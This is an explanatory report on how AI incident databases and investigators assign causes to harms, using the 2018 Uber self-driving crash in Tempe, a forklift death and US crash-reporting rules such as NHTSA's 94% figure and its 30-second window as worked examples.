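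The label "human" is especially uninformative here because it does not identify which human. The man who died, the managers responsible for workplace procedures and the engineers who chose an automatic restart would all get the same label, even though the remedies would be quite different.

The death was unintentional, but the timing of its cause is less clear. The death happened after deployment, but the automatic restart and the gap in the sensor field dated from the design. The database gives coding errors as an example of a pre-deployment cause. Only 22 of the 988 incidents are labelled pre-deployment, which probably reflects when harm reaches the news more than when engineers make mistakes.

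### What happens to the surroundings

"Other" covers a fifth of the risks in documents but only eight of 988 incidents. News reports tend to be more specific than lists of risks, which would leave fewer causes unspecified, but joint causes are surely more common than that. The AI Incident Database has dozens of entries on cars with driver assistance, where a person was supposed to supervise the system. If coders used "other" for interactions, those entries alone should exceed eight. Coders must therefore have put most joint causes under "AI" or "human".

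Slattery and colleagues started from a taxonomy that Roman Yampolskiy published in 2016, which listed deliberate acts, mistakes, the environment and the AI itself among the causes of dangerous AI. When they revised it to fit the risks they had collected, they removed the environment as a separate category.

A coder could still put the surroundings under "other", at least by the website's definition, but there is little opportunity to do so. When the surroundings act alone, the event stays out of the database. For example, if a gust of wind blows a parked delivery robot into a cyclist, the event would probably fail the admission test because the robot's AI played no part. When the surroundings act together with something that has its own label, the coder usually names that instead. If heavy rain blocks a driverless lorry's sensors and it hits someone, the event would pass the test, but the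 coder would probably name the lorry's AI as the main cause.

Other fields let investigators record environmental conditions alongside other causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an established accident-analysis scheme by Shappell and Wiegmann, in which environmental factors are among the preconditions for unsafe acts. An investigator can list a wet floor as a precondition and still record the mistake of the person who slipped. Most AI taxonomies have not adopted this approach. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes four causes of failure for systems such as telecoms and power networks: misconfigured AI, missed maintenance, security weaknesses and human error. The list does not include environmental causes such as storms.

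### Listing technical causes

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy allows several causes for each incident. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed it for events whose technical details outsiders seldom know. An annotator works from what the reports make clear towards what has to be inferred:

1. Identify the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition.
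2. Look up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal.
3. Use those incidents and expert knowledge to infer the methods behind the system, such as a particular kind of neural network.
4. Infer the technical failures that probably contributed, such as biased training data.

The annotator marks each label as "known", meaning nearly certain, or "potential", meaning more likely than usual. Each label has a supporting passage from the reports and, where needed, a comment explaining the choice.

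Pittaras and McGregor labeled the causes of 41 incidents, about 12% of the AI Incident Database at the time. They found an average of 3.78 technical failure causes per incident, and 51% of all their labels were only "potential". Choosing a single cause for each incident would have left out most of these causes and any record of uncertainty.

Annotators infer causes partly from earlier incidents, so they can repeat an early mistake when they label failures of similar systems. If the first few annotators blame biased data for failures in face recognition, later ones have a reason to do the same. Counts of "potential" causes therefore partly reflect what annotators already believed.

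The taxonomy also covers only technical causes. For the forklift, an annotator could list the automatic restart as a known cause and the gap in the sensor field as a potential one, since nobody saw where the man was kneeling. The annotation would leave out the missed emergency stop and the employer's procedures. Pittaras and McGregor accept that incidents usually have several kinds of causes, and planned to add the perspectives of other disciplines.

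### Six mechanisms of harm

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a CSET report, classifies harms by how they come about instead of by the party that caused them. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had annotated, then checked them on a random sample of 200.

| Mechanism | How the harm arises |
|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build a system for a harmful purpose |
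| AI misuse | Someone uses a system for harm against its developers' intentions |
| Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack makes a system behave harmfully |
| AI failures | A system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased output |
| Failures of human oversight | A team of people and machines fails |
| Integration harm | A system works as intended but does harm in the setting where someone has deployed it |

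The first three are intentional and the others unintentional. Hoffmann treats doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary, so the balance between the two groups depends partly on that convention.

A category for failures of human oversight covers harms that people and software cause together. In one of Hoffmann's examples, a testing company used voice recognition to catch people who had paid someone else to sit an English test. The software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two reviewers had to agree before the company invalidated a result, but they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government cancelled visas based on the results. Neither "AI" nor "human" alone would cover both the software and the reviewers. Calling it an oversight failure identifies something to fix, because checking the overall flagging rate would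 have revealed the problem.

Integration harm is the closest category to harm caused by a system's surroundings, though Hoffmann has workplaces and information environments in mind more than weather. For example, Amazon's search and recommendation systems promoted popular and relevant items, as their designers intended, but some of those items contained vaccine misinformation. The category also fits the forklift case, if the forklift counts as AI. The vehicle restarted as designed, but in a warehouse where plastic often tore and workers could reach under the forks.

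The table puts the three events through each scheme.

| Event | MIT entity | Technical failures | CSET mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned-voice scam | Human | Probably none | Misuse, or harm by design if the tool was built for fraud |
| Invented citations | AI, human or other | False output from the chatbot | AI failure and failure of human oversight |
| Forklift death | AI, human or other | Automatic restart, gap in the sensor field | Probably integration harm |

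Hoffmann notes that several mechanisms can operate at once, so the court filing can have two. This makes her scheme better than the entity field for choosing remedies, though not always easier to apply. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a fraudster misused an ordinary voice generator or bought one made for fraud.

### How often labellers agree

If two careful people often choose different entities for the same incident, small differences between the AI and human shares mean little. None of the main studies reports how often people agree on the entity field alone. Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether independent users can apply their taxonomy reliably.

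MIT came closest in its June 2026 pilot for the Tracker. Two reviewers independently labelled ten incidents and then settled their differences, and researchers compared eight language models' labels with the agreed ones. On the causal taxonomy, every model's agreement with those labels was well above the reviewers' original agreement with each other. But that result pools 30 labels across entity, intent and timing, and timing is nearly always "post-deployment". A model could score 80% with only five of the ten entities right if it got nine intents and all ten timings right.

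A larger study suggests that this concern is justified. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had two experts label each of 2,285 incidents and a third settle disagreements. The experts' overall agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This score may be too high, because both experts started from the same labels drafted by a language model, which made them more likely to agree.

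Zhang and colleagues then tested models on a fifth of the incidents and reported the results for each field separately. Their entity field had only two labels, AI and human.

| Field | Models given instructions only | Models trained on the experts' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | 65–69% correct | 80–82% correct |
| Intent | 71–75% correct | 78–79% correct |
| Timing | 91–93% correct | 93–94% correct |

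For models working from instructions alone, as the Tracker's does, the entity was the hardest of the three to classify. The Tracker uses a different model and allows a third label, so its error rate could be higher or lower. But if a third of its entity labels were wrong, the shares of 71% and 28% could be well off, unless the mistakes in each direction cancelled out. Training helped, but even the best model scored only 0.54 for the entity on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. This suggests it did poorly on the less common label.

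Smaller studies of other taxonomies give mixed results. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three authors labelled five AI security incidents and reached agreement scores of 0.65 to 0.78, while ChatGPT's agreement with them was around 0.55. The perfect score in *Evaluation Blindness* came from two people labelling 20 incidents. For *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a second reviewer checked all 487 records with the existing labels in view. The registry sensibly gives no agreement score, since the reviewer was not choosing labels independently.

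### How far the labels have spread

Sidhu and colleagues found in July 2026 that no taxonomy covered the whole AI Incident Database. The Tracker does aim to label every incident, but it runs on a separate website and relies on a language model. People have checked far fewer labels than the model has assigned. MIT plans to run a larger validation study and then reclassify the whole collection with a newer model and revised instructions.

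Sidhu and colleagues also question whether a taxonomy of possible risks can be adapted to events that have already happened. The entity field is difficult to adapt because a warning can leave the cause unspecified, while an investigator may know several causes and need to record them all. Sidhu and colleagues do not object to a database using several taxonomies at once, since an analyst studying technical failures and one studying injuries need different labels.

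A simpler change would be to let editors enter more than one cause. Agarwal and Nene compared the basic fields of the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC and found that neither had a field for causes. They proposed an "incident cause(s)" field for both root causes and contributing factors. For the forklift death, an editor could enter the automatic restart, the missed emergency stop and the strip of plastic without deciding which was the main cause.

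## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, as different bodies recorded it

Investigators who can list several causes still have to rank them, and the ranking depends heavily on what they want to know. A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows this well because so many bodies examined it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the car, was in the driver's seat.

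### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published the most detailed account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with a driving system it was still developing. The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path, partly from its earlier positions. But whenever the system changed an object's classification, it discarded those earlier positions. It treated anything classified as "other" as stationary.

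| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did | Where Vasquez was looking |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Down, towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.2 | Classified her as "other", and so as stationary | Down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would stay in the next lane | Down |
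| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay | Down, then up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Ended the delay, sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually | At the road |
| 0.02 | Switched off because Vasquez turned the steering wheel | At the road |

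The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had slowed a little before the impact, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Doing so might not have helped immediately, because Uber had not designed the system to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only by tracking the movements of someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian.

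Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It gave the system time to check that a hazard was real, and gave the operator time to take over. Uber introduced it because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the system could brake hard only if braking within Uber's limits would prevent the collision, not just to soften the impact. Those limits were a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road, and a cap on how quickly the braking could build up.

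The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking switched on, assuming perfect sensors. The simulated car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Early descriptions did not separate Uber's limits from Volvo's disabled system. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of the first findings, reports only that Uber did not enable emergency braking while the computer was driving.

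Very small changes might have saved Herzberg. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reports that, by police calculations, she needed to walk another 2.1 feet to clear the car, which takes about half a second at an ordinary pace. Many conditions therefore pass the but-for test, including the repeated reclassification, the disabled Volvo braking and Vasquez's downward glance.

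### One death, six questions

The bodies that dealt with the crash chose among these conditions according to the questions they had to answer.

| Record | Question | Causes it had no place for |
|---|---|---|
| First police inquiries | Was the driver fit to drive, and could she have seen Herzberg? | The software and Uber's decisions |
| NTSB report | What would prevent similar crashes? | Legal fault |
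| Criminal case | Did Vasquez commit a crime? | The conduct of anyone who was not a defendant |
| CSET's analysis | Did the AI's own behaviour have a direct link to the harm? | Failings by Vasquez, Uber's managers or Arizona, which do not affect the answer |
| AI Incident Database | Did an AI system play an important part in the events? | Human and organisational causes, except in the text of its reports |
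| Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries | Did someone die from an injury at work? | All of them, because the census excludes the event |

Vasquez gave the first explanation, telling police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). If that were right, the cause would be the darkness or Herzberg's own behaviour. The car's video seems to support her account, because Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact.

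Four days after the crash, however, police returned at the same time of night. An officer in dark clothing stood in the road with a bicycle while a colleague drove the same car towards her. The colleague could see her from 637 feet away, a distance the car would have covered in about ten seconds at its speed on the night of the crash. This is a generous estimate, since the colleague was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. But NTSB investigators who visited the site also found it much brighter than it looked in the video.

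Police and investigators collected different evidence about the two women. A police specialist examined Vasquez at the scene and found no grounds for a drug test, and Uber did not test her either, although its own policy required it. A federal laboratory found a high level of methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood. The NTSB had some basis for ruling out impairment in Vasquez, but it had no laboratory result for her.

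### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB separates the "probable cause" of an accident from the factors that contributed to it. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, and attributed that failure to distraction by her personal phone. It then listed several contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate assessment of risks, ineffective oversight of its operators and lack of measures against their complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to a poor safety culture
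- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

This statement omits the software's failure to classify Herzberg and the disabled Volvo braking. Both are among the report's 19 findings, where the NTSB treats them as risks that Uber should have managed. It reasons that a system in development will inevitably make mistakes, so safety depends on the safeguards around it. Vasquez was the last of those safeguards, and her inattention is a cause in the same way as the sentinel's absence in Mill's example.

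Someone who copied only the probable cause into a database would record a human error and nothing about automation. US crash researchers use a similar single label, the "critical reason". The probable cause is also a poor guide to what the NTSB wanted to change. None of its six recommendations addresses operators directly. Two went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, which the statement of causes does not mention. Two went to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle officials and one to Uber.

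Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, spread responsibility more widely in a statement attached to the report. He agreed that Vasquez had been complacent, but he also called Uber's decision to stop sending a second person in each car complacent. He criticised the federal regulator for issuing only voluntary guidance.

The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars its reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Its finding of probable cause is therefore not a verdict against Vasquez, although it is easy to read as one.

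### The criminal case

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and did not charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, NHPR reported.

Unlike the original charge of negligent homicide, endangerment does not require a finding that she caused Herzberg's death. It requires only that she exposed someone to a serious risk. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury heard the evidence or weighed her inattention against the design of the car.

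A trial might have settled what the operator was looking at. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. Her lawyers claimed that she was looking at a messaging app for Uber employees while the programme played, according to Fox News (2023). She had told the NTSB that she was using the tablet through which operators recorded problems with the car, but the tablet's data show no interaction at the time. She was not watching the road in any of these versions, but if her lawyers were right, her job contributed to the distraction.

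### The AI databases and the workers' census

CSET researchers Hoffmann and Frase worked from the same facts but with almost the opposite emphasis. They classed the crash as an AI harm and pointed to the model's difficulty in classifying people outside crosswalks as pedestrians. Under their direct link rule, it does not matter that Vasquez could also have prevented the death.

There is good evidence that Herzberg would have survived if the software had behaved differently. Uber simulated the crash with a version of its software from September 2018, which kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the simulation, the car identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked early enough to avoid her. This evidence comes from Uber itself, and because the newer software changed several features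 at once, the simulation does not isolate the effect of the classification error. But the direct link rule requires only that the harm would have been avoided if the system as a whole had behaved differently.

The crash also meets the AI Incident Database's current test for a system "implicated" in harm. It does so whether an editor compares what happened with the same machine behaving differently or with no automation at all, because the NTSB found that an attentive human driver would probably have avoided or softened the collision. In the forklift case, the answer depended on which comparison the editor made. Under the current rules, an entry would list the driving system as implicated and Uber as both its alleged developer and its alleged deployer, but neither of those two fields can record Vasquez's inattention.

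A coder using a scheme that allows only one main cause would have to choose between these accounts. One who followed the NTSB's probable cause would enter "human" in MIT's entity field, while one who followed CSET's explanation would enter "AI".

The Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries would include neither label, because it counts only people who die from injuries at work. Herzberg was crossing a road, and nothing in the investigation suggests that she was working. The only worker at the scene was Vasquez, who was unhurt. If Vasquez had died instead, the census would have counted her and named the car as the source, since she was riding in it. A tally of workers' deaths could show no deaths from automated cars even if the cars had killed many pedestrians who were not working.

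### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged, and the NTSB listed her failure first. This might fit the pattern that *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes, in which the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame despite having only limited control over what the system did. The operator then protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash.

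One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they shut off pumps that were cooling it. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also left a recurring filter problem unsolved for weeks. Newspapers nevertheless blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but she objects to treating their actions in isolation from the design and management that shaped them.

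Her definition has two parts, limited control and misplaced blame, and Vasquez's case only partly fits the first. Vasquez could take over at any moment by braking or steering. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who had misleading instruments, Vasquez could have seen the hazard by looking through the windscreen.

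This supports the obvious reply to Elish, that Uber paid Vasquez to watch the road and her failure to do so was serious. Her training lasted three weeks and covered pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, and Uber prohibited phone use at the wheel. She still looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

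But the reply assumes that an ordinary person could do the job reliably. The NTSB concluded from decades of research that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and worse when it rarely fails. It described long distraction like Vasquez's as a typical effect. She had already completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself.

Imagining another operator in Vasquez's seat is one way to separate her responsibility from Uber's. An attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg, so Vasquez's conduct made a difference. But Uber had reason to expect that some operators would be inattentive. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. The true number of violators was probably higher, because managers seldom reviewed video from the operator-facing cameras, and usually did so only after someone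 had reported a problem.

### Causes inside the company

Macrae's study covers much of what was outside Vasquez's control. He analysed 48 public documents about the crash, including the NTSB's files, Uber's safety reviews and investigative journalism. He identified 24 patterns of failure and grouped them as structural, organisational, technological, cultural and "epistemic", meaning failures to learn what the company needed to know.

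The organisational failures are the best documented because the evidence for them comes largely from the NTSB. Uber had no formal system for managing safety and no staff dedicated to the risks of testing on public roads. In autumn 2017 it reduced the operators in each car from two to one, which gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a colleague who might have objected to phone use. Arizona imposed few requirements on such tests.

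Macrae also cites press reports that Uber's managers concentrated on increasing the miles the cars drove, and that this influenced the decision to use one operator. In November 2017, managers reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and within days engineers restricted the car's emergency braking. A few days before the crash, a manager recommended that Uber drive the cars no more than necessary. These reports would help explain why Uber accepted the risks, but many rely on unnamed sources, and Macrae calls his framework provisional.

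Operators reportedly had to intervene once every one to three miles in the three weeks before the crash, which complicates the NTSB's explanation. If complacency comes from automation that rarely fails, intervening so often should have kept them alert. However, the figure may include many trivial interventions, and Vasquez's car had driven itself for the 19 minutes before the crash without any intervention.

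Macrae's method works well for finding causes but provides no way to rank them. The one-second delay appears under four of his patterns, so the number of patterns is not a count of separate causes. Some of the factors he lists, such as Uber's reported practice of paying its simulation engineers less than other engineers, may not have affected whether Herzberg died. He also classifies Vasquez's phone use as a weakness in supervision. This is useful to a company designing a safer test programme, but it leaves out her choice to break a rule she knew.

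The changes Uber made afterwards are the strongest evidence that others had control. By the time it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that sounded an alert when the driver looked away. The NTSB reported that Uber had also removed the one-second delay and worked with Volvo to keep the factory braking switched on. Within nine months of the crash, the companies had solved the conflict between the radars that had been the reason for disabling that braking.

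Vasquez was therefore only partly a moral crumple zone. It was fair to blame her for not watching the road, and the NTSB did not use her failure to excuse Uber in its full report. The criminal case fits Elish's pattern more closely, because Vasquez was punished although she had only a few seconds to act, while no one who had months to act was punished.

### The forklift death by comparison

Elish's idea fits the man at the bottling plant better. If investigators had used the NTSB's format, they could have named his failure to press the emergency stop as the probable cause, and the automatic restart, the gap in the sensor field and the employer's procedures as contributing factors. Claims Journal's report came close to naming his failure as the probable cause and left out the contributing factors.

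But he had less control than Vasquez, who could see the road and whose job was to watch for the car's mistakes. He was a dock coordinator dealing with a routine obstruction, and investigators did not establish that he knew the forklift would restart by itself. Because nobody paid him to supervise the machine, the case for looking beyond the nearest human is stronger in his case. Unlike Herzberg, he would also be counted in the workers' census.

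## Human error and automation in US road crash figures

The NTSB made 19 findings about the single crash in Tempe. Nobody can study millions of crashes in that detail, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has used simpler rules. Under one, researchers give each crash a single "critical reason", which is nearly always a driver's mistake. This is the origin of the popular claim that human error causes 94% of crashes. Another rule requires companies to report a crash if automation was engaged shortly before it, whoever was at fault. Those reports provide most of the public data on driverless cars, including the crash counts used to compare Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers.

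### Where the 94% figure comes from

Congress required NHTSA to study the events that lead up to crashes. For the resulting National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, researchers investigated 6,949 crashes between 2005 and 2007, according to NHTSA's data manual. Each crash involved at least one car or other light passenger vehicle damaged enough to need towing. The researchers went to the scene and recorded at least 600 items of information about the drivers, vehicles, road and surroundings.

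The famous figure appears in a two-page summary, NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015). The summary uses 5,470 of the crashes, weighted to represent about 2,189,000 nationwide. For each crash, researchers identified what the vehicles were doing beforehand, then the critical event that made the crash imminent, and then the critical reason for that event. They recorded other conditions separately as associated factors. If a driver looks at her phone on a wet bend and drifts into oncoming traffic, the critical event is crossing the centre line, the critical reason is her distraction, and the wet road is an associated factor.

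Researchers assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94% of crashes. They assigned it to the failure or degradation of a vehicle component in about 2% (±0.7 percentage points) and to the environment, such as slick roads or weather, in another 2% (±1.3). The rest had no known critical reason. NHTSA also divides the drivers' errors by type:

| Type of error | Example | Share of drivers with a critical reason |
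|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Not looking, or being distracted | 41% (±2.1) |
| Decision | Driving too fast, or misjudging a gap | 33% (±3.7) |
| Performance | Steering too sharply | 11% (±2.7) |
| Other | Falling asleep | About 15% |

NHTSA warns in the same summary that a critical reason is not the cause of the crash and does not assign fault. It describes the critical reason as the last event in the causal chain, which largely explains the result, because a driver is usually the last person who could have prevented a crash. The engineer who designed a wide, straight road that encourages speeding and the manufacturer who left out automatic braking made their choices years earlier. The vehicle category covers parts that fail or wear out, so it excludes a poorly designed car whose parts were all working.

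If researchers extended the scheme to warehouses, they would probably assign a human critical reason to the forklift death at the bottling plant too. No component is known to have failed, since the vehicle seems to have restarted and lowered its forks as designed. The remaining candidates for the critical reason are the missed emergency stop and possibly the strip of plastic, as part of the environment. The automatic restart would be at most an associated factor.

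### Why 94% is a poor forecast

An automated car has to recognise hazards and choose what to do, and it can fail at either, as Uber's did in Tempe. The survey could not measure how often that would happen because there were no driverless cars in ordinary traffic in 2005. Supporters of self-driving cars have often treated the figure as a forecast, reasoning that if drivers' errors cause 94% of crashes, removing drivers would prevent about that many, which assumes that automated cars make no mistakes.

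A machine doesn't get drunk or look at a phone, so it should avoid many recognition errors, and good control software should avoid most performance errors. These two types account for 52% of drivers' critical reasons, or about 49% of all crashes in the survey. But decision errors depend partly on what the designers want the car to do. If a company programs its cars to keep up with speeding traffic, they will repeat one of the decisions that make human drivers crash.

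Another objection is that researchers assigned a critical reason to only one party in each crash. The crashes involved an estimated 3,945,000 drivers, of whom 2,046,000, or 52%, received a critical reason. Replacing one of the other drivers with a perfect machine might not have prevented the crash, because someone else made the last mistake. The forecast therefore makes more sense for a distant future in which every car is automated than for a city where a few robotaxis share the road with human drivers.

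A driver's error can be necessary for a crash without being the easiest thing to change. A lower speed limit or a barrier between lanes might have prevented the same crash. The shares for drivers, vehicles and the environment add up to about 100% only because researchers assigned each crash one critical reason. If they had counted every but-for cause, the total would have been far higher.

The figure is still reasonable evidence that better driving could prevent a large majority of crashes. It comes from investigators who went to the scene, and it shows that in nearly all of these crashes the last failure was something a driver did or failed to do. A better driver in the same car on the same road could have avoided many of them. The figure is not a strict upper limit on preventable crashes, because a careful automated car might also slow down on an icy road and avoid a crash that researchers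 would have assigned to the environment. But it can't show how much better any particular automated car drives, which requires data on crashes involving real automated cars.

### The 30-second rule

NHTSA began collecting data on crashes involving vehicle automation in 2021 through its Standing General Order, which applies to named manufacturers and operators. The order covers two kinds of automation. An automated driving system is meant to do all the driving, at least under certain conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but the driver must pay attention throughout.

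The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes on publicly accessible roads if the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. "Engaged" includes an attempt to switch the system on, even if the system rejected it. A car can count as involved without touching anything if its steering or braking contributed to someone else's crash. The company must report even an unverified allegation that the car contributed.

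The 2025 amendment kept the 30-second window but changed which crashes companies must report and how quickly. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), a request to renew approval for collecting the reports, compares the old and new rules.

| Type of crash | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | Report within one day | Report within five days |
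| A pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is involved | Report within one day | Report within five days, if a vehicle strikes that person |
| An airbag deploys | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Report within five days | Report within five days, but only for automated driving systems |
| Minor crash with an automated driving system | Report monthly | Report monthly if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car was the only vehicle or struck something |

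NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline because companies had to keep staff available at weekends to meet it, while the agency's own follow-up often took several days to begin. It also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they have different information.

NHTSA does not seem to have amended its crash reporting order again in the first half of 2026. The agency's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, listed amendments only in 2021, 2023 and 2025 when its data ran to mid-May 2026. In May, NHTSA asked to continue collecting the reports for three more years.

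A time window lets a company determine whether it must report a crash without first deciding what caused it. The company may be able to tell from the vehicle's log whether the system was on, whereas a dispute about cause can last for years, and the company has an interest in blaming someone else. The window also prevents the company from leaving out a crash on the grounds that the system switched off just before impact, as Uber's did 0.02 seconds before the car hit Elaine Herzberg. Since NHTSA uses the reports to look for safety defects, it can collect reports on a broad range of crashes and investigate the causes later.

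The order doesn't cover the forklift, which was not built for public roads, but the order's test would be easy to apply to it. The vehicle was in automatic mode within 30 seconds of the man's death, so the company would have to report the death within five days. Nobody would need to decide whether the missed emergency stop or the automatic restart was to blame.

### What the window overcounts and misses

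The most detailed study of these reports comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined reports from July 2021 to December 2024 on cars that can drive without human supervision in certain conditions. They first reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents. In 107 of those, a person had been driving before the impact for longer than it takes to avoid a crash. Others happened off public roads or were not really crashes, such as when a car ran over small debris.

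That left 736 crashes with enough detail to classify. The automated car was stationary in 429 of them (58%) and was the striking vehicle in only 68 (9%). Teoh and colleagues judged it to be the primary contributor in 52 crashes and possibly in another 25. Counting all 736 as caused by automation would therefore overstate the number roughly tenfold.

Even measures of severity can mislead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined a larger set of reports and found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. This is odd because the automated car is usually the one that gets hit, often while stationary. Jang attributes the difference to companies recovering a car whenever it can't resume driving itself, which may be only because the crash knocked a sensor out of place.

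The 2025 amendment will reduce the number of trivial reports but introduces a new distortion. A company generally no longer has to report a crash in which another driver bumps its robotaxi and does less than $1,000 of damage, but it must still report one in which the robotaxi does the bumping. The proportion of reports in which the automated car hits something could therefore rise after June 2025 even if the cars drive as before. Although the distinction is about who struck whom rather than who was at fault, it brings part of a causal judgement back into the rule for which crashes must be reported.

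The order also misses some harm. It does not cover a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching anyone, because that is not a crash. If a driver-assistance system puts a car in a dangerous position and the driver takes control 40 seconds before the collision, the crash falls outside the reporting window. More importantly, a company can report only crashes it knows about. Most cars with Level 2 systems are privately owned, and some send little or no data to the manufacturer. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with good data connections may report more crashes because it learns of more.

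This makes comparisons between car makers very unreliable. Electrek, a trade news site, reports that Tesla accounts for roughly 85% of the industry's driver-assistance reports, with nearly 4,000 crashes. But Electrek believes that Tesla's systems also drive more miles than any other company's. The order does not require companies to report how many cars they have or how far they travel, so the reports alone can't be used to calculate crash rates.

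### Tesla's five-second rule

Tesla publishes safety figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, using a much shorter window. Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, reports in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla counts a crash if the system was active within five seconds of it. Tesla's reason is that drivers need time to recognise a hazard and take over. Like NHTSA, Tesla counts crashes regardless of blame, which Koopman considers good practice.

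The two windows give different answers when a driver takes over between five and 30 seconds before a crash. At 60 mph, a car travels 440 feet in five seconds and half a mile in 30. If the system drifts towards the wrong exit and the driver takes over but hits a barrier ten seconds later, NHTSA's rule counts the automation as engaged, while Tesla's does not. If Tesla then counts the crash as manual driving, this lowers its crash rate with the system and raises the rate without it. However, the longer window includes more crashes that the system did not contribute to. Neither NHTSA's public data nor Tesla's account of its method shows how many crashes fall between the two limits.

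The types of crash also differ. Koopman notes that Tesla identifies severe crashes mostly by whether airbags or similar safety devices deployed, but a car can badly injure a pedestrian without setting off its airbags. NHTSA requires a report whenever a car with Level 2 assistance engaged strikes a pedestrian, even if no airbag deploys.

Tesla compares its results with a national average that it calculates from government data by dividing the miles that all US vehicles travel by the estimated number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. A car can need towing without its airbags deploying, so the national average may include crashes that would not count in Tesla's own figures, which would make Tesla look better. The average also omits crashes that nobody reports to the police, which would make Tesla look worse. Koopman concludes that the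 national crash rate is too high for a fair comparison with similar cars.

Tesla's figure for minor collisions is weaker still, because it uses no national data on minor collisions. Tesla estimates the national minor-collision rate by multiplying the national rate of major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars.

Tesla considers the comparison between its own cars driven with and without the system to be the most valid, and this comparison avoids many differences in vehicles and data collection. But drivers choose when to switch the system on, and they may drive manually in places or weather that they expect it to handle badly. A lower crash rate with the system could partly reflect those choices. Because the driver is supposed to supervise, the result also measures the driver and the system together.

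### Waymo's crash rates

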